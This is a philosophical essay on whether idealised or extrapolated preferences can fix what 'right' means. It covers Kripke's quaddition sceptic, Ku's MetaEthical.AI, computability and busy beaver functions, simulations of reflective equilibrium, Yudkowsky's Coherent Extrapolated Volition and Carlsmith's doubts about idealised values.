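Suppose a cosmic ray hits a calculator, and it gives 1,959 as the answer to 19 × 103, even though every particle in it has obeyed the laws of physics. *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* concludes that the answer is wrong only in the sense that the calculator departed from the question we had in mind. This account makes sense for calculators because people design them for a purpose. But nobody designed the human brain, so it isn't clear whose question a moral mistake departs from.

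A commenter called Richard asked what would make it true, when two people disagree about what is right, that one of them is miscalculating rather than that they are asking different questions. Someone suggested that a person's question is whatever computation their brain performs when they wonder what they should do. Richard replied that the physical facts about a brain fit many different computations, depending on how we simplify them.

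Saul Kripke presented a general version of this problem in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. You work out that 68 + 57 is 125, but a sceptic tells you that the answer should be 5, because you have always used '+' for 'quaddition':

*x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.*

All the sums you have ever done fit this rule as well as they fit addition. The sceptic challenges you to find a fact about yourself that makes it true that you meant plus and not quus, without questioning your memory or your arithmetic.

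Citing a general method you learned doesn't answer the sceptic, who can question what you meant by the words that describe it. Suppose the method is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. By 'count' you might have meant 'quount', which gives the same results as counting for small heaps but different ones for large heaps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that any further rule you offer can be questioned in the same way.

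The most widely discussed answer is that you mean addition because you are disposed to reply with the sum. You were disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked you. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems for this view, all of which matter for extrapolated volition.

One objection to explaining meaning by dispositions is that human dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. A function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits all your dispositions. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary things have dispositions they could never display. A glass would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. But Paul Boghossian pointed out that the glass could be there and still be the same sort of glass.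 To add the enormous numbers, you might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that you could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that you have the potential to be world champion now.

The same problem arises if the extrapolation lets someone consider far more arguments than a human brain could hold. Kripke's sceptic says we have no idea how people would respond if we stuffed extra matter into their brains, and that they might go insane. We could stipulate that the enlarged mind keeps applying the person's present standards, but this assumes that those standards already cover the new cases, which the sceptic doubts.

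Another problem is systematic error. Suppose someone always forgets to carry, and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to call this a mistake, but if what they mean depends on what they are disposed to say, then they mean some other function, and 28 is correct. Now suppose Karl gives little weight to the suffering of foreigners, and would still do so however long he thought about it. He might be misapplying a function that counts everyone equally, or correctly applying one that doesn't. Richard worried that, on Yudkowsky's view, nobody could be *stubbornly* wrong, because an error that no argument could remove would become part of the person's true morality.

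The remaining problem is that a disposition seems to concern what you *would* answer, while the meaning of '+' seems to determine what you *ought* to answer. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning is normative in this way.

One reply to the sceptic is that addition is a simpler rule than quaddition, but we normally use simplicity as a guide to which hypothesis is true, and the sceptic wants to know what would make either one true. Another reply is that meaning addition is a basic fact about you, which nothing else explains. Kripke called this reply desperate, though perhaps irrefutable. Yudkowsky can't easily use it, because his reductionist theory would then rest on an unexplained fact about meaning.

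Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposes that we stop looking for a fact that determines what someone means. We may say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough. This seems adequate for a grocer counting apples, but it is less helpful in ethics, where people agree less. It also relies on a community, whereas the individual version of extrapolated volition relies on one person.

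The sceptic's argument applies to every word, so it isn't a special reason to reject a theory about moral words. If nobody could answer it, 'water' and 'plus' would have no definite meaning either. But it does show that a complete description of Karl's brain isn't enough to settle what his words mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, a theory also needs a principle linking such facts to meanings, because otherwise we could pair them however we liked. Arbital refers to the procedure that your brain "currently represents and tries to carry out", but doesn't provide such a principle.

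### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku has tried to supply such a procedure with MetaEthical.AI, a theory of what people value and what is right, written as a computer program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) sets out its two large assumptions, which are unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. The program is supposed to specify what values are, given all the physical facts, so it doesn't have to discover how brains work.

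The program goes roughly as follows, according to Ku's outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019):

1. **Describe the brain.** Begin with a mathematical model of how each state of the brain causes later ones.
2. **Look for a decision algorithm that the brain implements.** This is a system of beliefs, preferences and ways of choosing. There has to be a translation from brain states into states of the algorithm, and it has to pass a test. Letting the brain run and then translating the result must give the same decision as translating first and then running the algorithm.
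3. **Choose the best algorithm.** It should give a compressed description of how the brain works and explain as much as possible. It should also have coherent degrees of belief and pursue its goals effectively, including its goals about what to value.
4. **Say what its states are about.** Some states refer to sense experiences, and all other contents are logical and causal combinations of these.
5. **Improve the person's values.** Simulate every way in which the person's mind could continue. Give more weight to a continuation if it is likely, if it satisfies the person's own standards for deciding what to value, and if it remains recognisably the same agent. Then combine the values of all the continuations.
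6. **Combine people.** Express everyone's improved values in terms of events in the world, so that they are comparable, and use a social welfare function to turn them into one ranking.

Let *T*(*b*) be the state that follows brain state *b*, *D*(*s*) the state that follows state *s* of the algorithm, and *f* the translation. The test in step 2 is whether *f*(*T*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*)).

Step 3 contains the beginnings of an answer to Kripke's sceptic. A description of you as using quaddition needs an extra clause about numbers from 57 upwards, so it compresses your brain's workings less well than a description of you as using addition. On this theory, you mean addition *because* the best overall interpretation of your brain is one on which you do. Simplicity therefore helps determine what you mean, rather than providing evidence for some further fact about it.

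It is less clear why these are the right criteria. The shortest description of a smoker might be that they want to do exactly what they do, which is smoke and tell people they want to stop. Ku's other criteria could favour a more natural interpretation, on which the smoker wants cigarettes but also wants not to want them. But somebody has to decide how much compression to give up for a more coherent interpretation. Depending on that choice, Karl might be misapplying an impartial standard or correctly applying a partial one, and we can't determine which choice is right by examining his brain.

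A commenter had a similar worry about step 5, which is supposed to exclude "distortions" of a person's values, and commented that what one person considers a bias, another may consider a taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own standards for what to value. This keeps moral terms out of the definition, but it relies on step 3 having found the correct standards.

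In a discussion of Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI* (2021), another critic suggested that values are parts of a story we tell to make sense of people, so we shouldn't expect to find values first and fit them into a model of the world later. Ku answered that the aim was to specify people's values as correctly as possible, and that a practical system could use approximations.

### Deciding what the question means

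We don't need to interpret anyone's brain if people can tell us what they mean. Luke Muehlhauser takes this approach in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), starting from the puzzle about whether a tree makes a sound if it falls where nobody can hear it. Separating two meanings of 'sound' resolves the dispute, because the tree does make a sound if the word means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in somebody's mind.

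Muehlhauser treats moral words in the same way. If Railton asks whether capitalism is the best economic system, we should ask what he means by 'best'. If he defines it by the approval of informed, impartial people, his question is a factual one, and Muehlhauser thinks the evidence suggests the answer is no. If a theologian defines 'ought' by God's approval, Muehlhauser answers that there is no God to approve of anything. He answers yes to Moore's question, "but is it good?", because the speaker has just said what they mean by 'good'.

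On this view, the speaker's definition fixes what a moral word refers to, so the reference can vary between speakers. Muehlhauser says this counts as moral realism in one sense, because each definition can pick out real facts, and as anti-realism in another, because there is no single true theory of morality.

The critic who proposed the pi example thought that moral disputes were more like the old dispute about fire than the puzzle about sound. Some people believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and others that they combined with oxygen. Both sides were arguing about the same thing, and a phlogiston theorist couldn't have settled it by saying, "By 'fire' I mean the release of phlogiston." The critic also imagined two board members debating which kind of machine to build. One says it should follow strict duties, and the other says it should produce the best results.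 If each defines "should" by their own theory, both claims are true, but the board members still have to decide which machine to build.

Muehlhauser accepts that people often don't know what they mean, and suspects that their definitions of 'ought' never quite match what they mean by it. He calls relying on stated definitions 'austere' metaethics, and contrasts it with 'empathic' metaethics, which would study the mental processes that lead someone to ask a moral question and use them to work out what the person is asking. Empathic metaethics is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Ku are attempting, so it also needs an answer to Kripke's sceptic.

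### Must a reduction be computable?

Arbital says extrapolated volition is reductionist because rightness is the sort of thing we could potentially compute. But a word can refer to something definite that no procedure can compute, and the standard example is the *busy beaver function*.

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of instructions. Some machines run for ever and the others eventually stop. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any machine with *n* internal states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts with a blank tape. There are finitely many such machines for each *n*, so BB(*n*) is always a definite number. It is 6 for two states, 21 for three, 107 for four and 47,176,870 for five. *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* mentions a six-state machine that runs for about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps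 before stopping, and people have since found others that take longer to stop.

No program can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*:

1. Suppose a program could.
2. Then we could take any machine with *n* states, compute BB(*n*), and run the machine for that many steps.
3. If it was still going after that, it would never stop.
4. So we would have a mechanical way to find out whether any machine ever stops.
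5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such way.
6. So no program can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*.

The busy beaver function is uncomputable, but 'BB(1,000)' still refers to one particular number. Similarly, a theory could identify rightness with a function of people's wants that no program could compute, and this would be a reduction as long as the definition contained no moral terms. Ku's program comes close to being an example. It measures compression by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols, which is uncomputable. Ku reports knowing of no other uncomputable part, and says that a finite approximation could replace this one. The replacement would make the theory computable without making it any more reductionist.

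Computability is not enough for a reduction. A program could classify an act as right whenever its English description had an even number of letters. That rule is easy to compute but has nothing to do with rightness.

The correct moral verdicts could be computable even if no reduction of goodness were true. Suppose Moore was right that goodness is simple and non-natural. For any list of a million acts, some program prints the correct verdict on each, because every possible list of verdicts has a program that prints it. We might have no idea which program this was, and it wouldn't explain what goodness is. So extrapolated volition may count as reductionist, but only if Yudkowsky can describe the procedure, and say why 'right' refers to its result, without using moral terms.

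Making a procedure computable forces its author to be explicit. A programmer has to specify what counts as considering 'good' arguments 'carefully', which a philosopher can leave undefined. When someone asked how MetaEthical.AI would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, Ku realised that ranking outcomes wasn't enough and that the program would also have to rank gambles. A programmer can still hide a moral judgement in a number, such as the weight on coherence in Ku's third step, but other people can find the number and ask for a justification.

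A computable procedure also has to stop with an answer, and most descriptions of long reflection don't guarantee that. If we could run the procedure, or something close to it, we could learn from the result. Arbital's example is a machine intelligent and trustworthy enough to predict your views. If it predicts that longer reflection would turn you against eating cows, then on Yudkowsky's theory you have learned something about whether eating them is right.

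This benefit depends on how much computing the procedure takes. Ku describes the complexity of MetaEthical.AI as possibly "super-duper exponentially exponential", so nobody will ever run the full version. To someone deciding whether to eat a cow, a function that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute is no more useful than an uncomputable one. They would need an approximation, and some reason to think its errors were small.

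## What if the procedure gives no single answer?

Even with unlimited computing power, extending a person's way of deciding might not lead to one answer. Suppose Ruth wants to decide who should have her savings when she dies. She is undecided, and there are three arguments that she hasn't heard yet:

- **Equality:** a stranger's child matters as much as her own children, so the money should go where it does the most good.
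- **Family:** parents owe their own children special care, so the money should go to them.
- **Simplicity:** people use exceptions to excuse themselves, so a person should choose one principle and allow no exceptions to it.

Ruth makes either equality or family her principle, depending on which she hears first, and treats the other as a reason for an exception. Once she hears the simplicity argument, she drops any exception she has made and refuses to make new ones.

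If she hears the arguments in the order equality, simplicity, family, she leaves everything to strangers, but if she hears them in reverse order, she leaves everything to her children. Both views are stable, because hearing the arguments again wouldn't change either. Each view results from three of the six possible orders.

Ruth starts with the same mind and hears the same arguments in every case. If 'right', as she uses it, refers to the result of extending her way of deciding, it isn't clear which result it refers to. A theorist could stipulate an order for the arguments, but there may be nothing about Ruth that favours one order over another.

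Reflection might also never stop. Suppose Ruth learns that she would have reached the opposite view if she had heard the arguments in a different order. She distrusts her view and switches to the other one. But that view depends on the order just as much, so she switches back, and could go on like this for ever.

A further problem arises if reflection always leads Ruth to one view and always leads her brother to another. Each of them then has a definite answer, but the answers differ.

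These failures are independent. Ruth's two endings would be a problem even if she were the only person alive. They are a bigger problem for an idealised-preference theorist than for someone who thinks moral facts don't depend on reflection, who can say that at least one of the endings is mistaken. The idealised-preference theorist can't say this, because on their theory there is no further fact that an ending could fail to match.

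### Answers reached only in the limit

Reflection that goes on for ever can still have an answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens if we allow a decision procedure to "change its mind" any finite number of times. Such a procedure prints a series of yeses and noes, and the last one is always correct, but nothing indicates that it is the last. E. Mark Gold published a closely related idea in the same issue of the journal.

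For example, no ordinary procedure can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever stop. But you could answer "no" at once, start the machine, and change your answer to "yes" if it stops. Your final answer is then always correct, and you change it at most once. If the machine runs for ever, though, you will never be sure that "no" is final.

The same method works for the busy beaver function. We start every machine with *n* states and record the largest number of steps any of them has taken before stopping. Eventually the record reaches BB(*n*) and never changes again, although there is no general method for determining when this has happened.

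To apply this to ethics, let *g*(*x*, *t*) be a person's verdict on an act *x* after *t* steps of reflection. Then:

*x is right if and only if there is some step T such that g(x, t) = yes for every t from T onwards.*

On this definition, 'right' refers to what a person would eventually approve of and never stop approving of. The definition contains no moral terms, so it is still a reduction. But it gives less practical help than a procedure that stops, because someone whose opinion of revenge hasn't changed in a thousand years of reflection might still change it later.

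A person's views may also never all be settled at the same time. If there are infinitely many moral questions, each could have its own *T*, with no *T* late enough for all of them. So a theorist who uses this definition can't always imagine a fully improved person and ask what that person wants.

The definition doesn't help Ruth. If she keeps switching, she never settles on leaving her money to strangers or on leaving it to her children. If she stops switching, her final verdict depends on the order of the arguments.

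### Simulated reflection

Philosophers have begun to investigate these failures with computer models of reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of moral judgments and principles.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent both as sets of sentences. An agent's commitments are the sentences the agent accepts. A theory is a consistent set of principles, and it accounts for a commitment if the principles logically imply it. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

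*Z* = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

'Account' measures how closely the theory's implications match the agent's commitments. 'Systematicity' is higher when a few principles imply a lot, and 'faithfulness' is higher when the agent has kept more of their original commitments. The three weights add up to one, and in the main examples they are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

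The agent chooses the theory that scores best with their present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always stops, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. Their model still allows more than one possible end point.

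In one example with seven sentences, sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. An agent who starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7 can build an equally good theory on 1 or on 2, but can't use both because they contradict each other. A random choice between equally good revisions then decides where the agent ends up. If the agent starts by rejecting sentence 6, sentence 1 gives the better theory.

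In 500 runs from random starting points, 95% ended with the highest possible score. In 75% of those, the theory also implied all of the agent's commitments and nothing else, which counts as a "full" equilibrium. In 500 runs that varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) reports on a project that tested this model and three variants under a wide range of settings. The project's simulations measured how often the original model leads to agreement, using 13,000 randomly generated networks of seven sentences, two random starting points for each network, and weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

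| What the simulations compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting points that led to a full equilibrium: was it the only one? | Yes for 10,440 of 13,621 (77%) |
| Two starting points with one full equilibrium each: was it the same one? | Yes for 648 of 2,444 pairs (27%) |
| Two agents' commitments: were they consistent with each other? | 7% of pairs before reflection, 31% after |

Reflection brought agents closer together but usually didn't make them agree. But 17% of the pairs that began with consistent commitments ended with inconsistent ones.

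Another set of simulations covered every possible starting point in 30 networks. In a typical network, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but only about 22 different equilibria were reached. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views. But it did not rule out any individual opinion, because in all 30 networks every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another.

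In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter model agents who consider one case at a time, which is closer to Ruth's situation. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. For a lie, these might be whether it harms someone, whether it benefits the liar, whether it breaks a promise and whether it deceives a friend. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance for differences from it. For example, an agent might count a lie as wrong if it differs from the worst kind in at most one feature.

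In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, an agent whose intuition about a case conflicts with their rule can change the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or come back to the case later. Every agent eventually reaches an equilibrium by design, but the ten agents reached nearly ten different equilibria unless they had a lot in common.

Agents were much more likely to agree if they began with the same rule, considered the cases in the same order, agreed about which features mattered most and resolved conflicts in similar ways. Even then, agreement wasn't guaranteed. Agents with more intuitions usually agreed less, because each intuition could create another conflict, which different agents might resolve differently.

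### From simulated agents to people

These models show that flawless reasoners can reach different views without prejudice or ignorance, even from the same starting point. An idealised-preference theorist therefore can't assume that people would agree just because they all reasoned well.

We can infer much less about people from the percentages. Real moral outlooks contain far more than seven sentences, which probably creates many more ties. But people's starting points aren't random. Nearly everyone cares about pain, children and fairness, so people might agree more than the simulated agents do.

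People also talk to one another, which the simulated agents don't. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared information would agree much more quickly. This would reduce differences between people, but it might only move order-dependence from individuals to the group. For example, if everyone in a village agrees with whoever speaks first, a different first speaker could have led them to agree on something else.

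The results also depend on the weights. In further simulations, agents more often ended with consistent commitments when systematicity counted for more, so a theorist who wanted agreement could raise its weight. But the theorist would have to justify this, and Enoch's point about the watch applies here too, because simplicity can't help us find the moral truth if moral truth is whatever reflection produces.

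### Spread, muddle and the volition of humankind

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. It should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. This is a plan for a machine rather than a definition of 'right', but it deals directly with the possibility that extrapolation gives no clear answer. It uses three measures:

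- **Spread** is how unpredictable or random an extrapolated volition is. For example, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is how far a volition conflicts with itself. You might not want a banana if you had one, but complain if you didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self.

Ruth's two endings are an example of spread, and her endless switching resembles muddle. Yudkowsky's notion of spread includes outcomes that depend on quantum chance, on facts we don't know and on calculations too long to complete. A machine deciding whether to act can treat these cases alike, because it can't predict the outcome in any of them. But a metaethicist needs to separate them, since an unknown fact or a long calculation leaves a single answer that we don't know, while chance may leave no single answer.

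For humanity's volition to be *coherent*, many people's extrapolated volitions must strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A clear, strong preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. The machine also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky's example is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them.

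If people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine shouldn't guess. It should leave the problem for its programmers or shut down safely. (By the time he published the paper, Yudkowsky already doubted that the rules about how much agreement to require belonged in the machine's initial design.)

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that all disagreements result from misunderstanding, and cite Yudkowsky's proposal when describing that idea. They think societies hold together because people have ways of managing conflicts that no argument will resolve. The criticism is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky, who planned for the possibility that people's volitions wouldn't cohere. But his proposal gives the machine nothing to do when volitions don't cohere, and a society still has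 to make a decision in those cases.

He also considered the possibility that different ways of starting the extrapolation would lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. This didn't trouble him as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. That attitude is sensible for an engineer, but a theory of what 'right' refers to can't rely on it, because the theory would have to say which procedure's standard determines what counts as nice.

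### Carlsmith's doubts

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith argues that even one person's idealised values may be indefinite. He imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain why to the present Joe, except to say that it is a bit like happiness. He tells the present Joe that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead.

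Galaxy Joe may have discovered something wonderful, or the process that created him may have replaced Carlsmith's values with something alien. Carlsmith doubts that any fact settles which is true. In Yudkowsky's terms, the distance between the two Joes is too great for us to tell whether the extrapolation has preserved anything that matters to the original.

A smaller example is a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or logical errors. You are an altruist, and you know it would convert you too. You will approve of having read the novel if the extrapolation includes it, and be glad you avoided it otherwise. Each version of you endorses the procedure that produced it, so asking them doesn't settle which procedure is better.

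Carlsmith finds no privileged way to choose the procedure, whether he relies on the facts, a person's present attitudes or their idealised ones. He compares a person who is torn about how to reflect with a group that can't agree on a voting system. Telling the group to decide by using the best system wouldn't help, because they disagree about which system is best.

Carlsmith thinks some indefiniteness may be tolerable. There are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a person must lose to be bald. Similarly, his possible idealised selves might want very different things, but none of the remotely plausible ones would devote their lives to eating bricks. He can therefore be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake for him, without knowing which self is the right one.

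When a person's idealised selves disagree, Carlsmith thinks the person eventually has to create an answer instead of discovering one. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, since idealised selves are only advisers.

Having to choose between advisers would change how we classify the theory. Someone can still have true or false beliefs about what each adviser would say. But a decision to trust one adviser over another isn't true or false, and it looks a lot like one of Gibbard's plans. If moral judgments depend on such decisions, cognitivism is at best partly correct.

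### What happens to the word 'right'

If the procedure gives several answers, cognitivists could also turn to relativism, which Jackson accepted as a fallback. In his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, he says he hopes and believes that moral opinion would converge, and he says ordinary moral thought assumes it would. If it wouldn't, he says, we should read his account as describing rightness *for a moral community*, a group of people who would converge on one mature morality. Members of different communities would then mean different things by 'right'.

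A relativist version of Jackson's theory would still be cognitivist and naturalist, but it would reduce only 'right for this community', not plain 'right'. It would also conflict with the assumption of convergence that he finds in ordinary moral thought. And relativism doesn't obviously help Ruth, because even in a community of one, her views could end up in either of two places, depending on the order in which she hears the arguments. We could say that leaving her money to strangers is right relative to one order, but she hasn't heard the arguments yet and wants to know now what is right.

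Another response is that the reference of 'right' is indeterminate. On this view, both endings are equally good candidates for what Ruth's word refers to. A common treatment of vague words then gives these rules:

- 'x is right' is true if x is right by the standard of every ending.
- 'x is right' is false if x is not right by the standard of any ending.
- Otherwise, 'x is right' is neither true nor false.

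Suppose Ruth would condemn gambling the money away at both endings of the procedure, but would approve of leaving everything to strangers at only one. Then "it is right to gamble the money away" is false, but "it is right to leave everything to strangers" has no truth value. Moral judgments could still be beliefs, even though some moral sentences would be neither true nor false.

A theorist could instead define an act as right if and only if every ending approves of it. The claim 'it is right to leave everything to strangers' is then simply false, since one ending disapproves. The claim that one of Ruth's two options is right is also false on this definition, but it is true if reference is indeterminate, because each ending approves of one of them.

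The definition must also require that there be at least one ending. If Ruth's reflection never stopped, "every ending approves of murder" would be vacuously true, because there would be no ending that failed to approve of it.

Smith's definition requires agreement among *all* fully rational agents, and he accepts that without it, claims about what is desirable or right would be false. Baumgaertner and Lassiter cite him as seeming to make convergence a condition of moral realism. But rational agents might converge on some questions and not others. If they all wanted children to be safe but disagreed about inheritance, only claims about inheritance would be false. A full error theory follows if they share no relevant desires, which becomes more likely as we count more unusual minds as rational.

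The table shows how each response would treat the claim that it is right for Ruth to leave everything to strangers.

| Response | The claim about Ruth | Classification of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Relativism | True relative to one ending and false relative to the other | Cognitivist and naturalist, but with no single standard |
| Indeterminate reference | Neither true nor false | Cognitivist about judgments, but some moral sentences lack a truth value |
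| Only what all endings share | False | Cognitivist and naturalist, with fewer things counting as right |
| Error theory | False, like every claim that something is right | Cognitivist and anti-realist, with no moral facts left to be natural |
| Personal choice | Depends on a decision about which ending to trust | Partly non-cognitivist |

An online critic of extrapolated volition objected that a typical person's morality might not cohere when extrapolated, in which case Yudkowsky's 'right' wouldn't refer to anything. The critic thought 'right' should still mean something in such a world, because a correct theory should serve us at least as well as our present preferences do, and a theory on which 'right' refers to nothing does worse.

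A word can have a meaning without referring to anything. Nineteenth-century astronomers used 'Vulcan' for a planet closer to the sun than Mercury, and we understand them although there is no such planet. But astronomers could stop looking for Vulcan, whereas Ruth still has to decide what to do with her money.

Yudkowsky could add that 'right' refers to a person's present preferences whenever the extrapolation fails. But if one unresolved question counted as failure, Marco's uncertainty about inheritance would make his present wish to burn down the warehouse count towards what is right, even if every possible ending condemned it. It would be better to treat each question separately, so that extrapolation settles the questions on which the endings agree and present preferences settle the rest. That still wouldn't help Ruth, who was undecided before she heard any of the arguments. The critic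 also allowed that a better definition of extrapolation or coherence might save the general approach.
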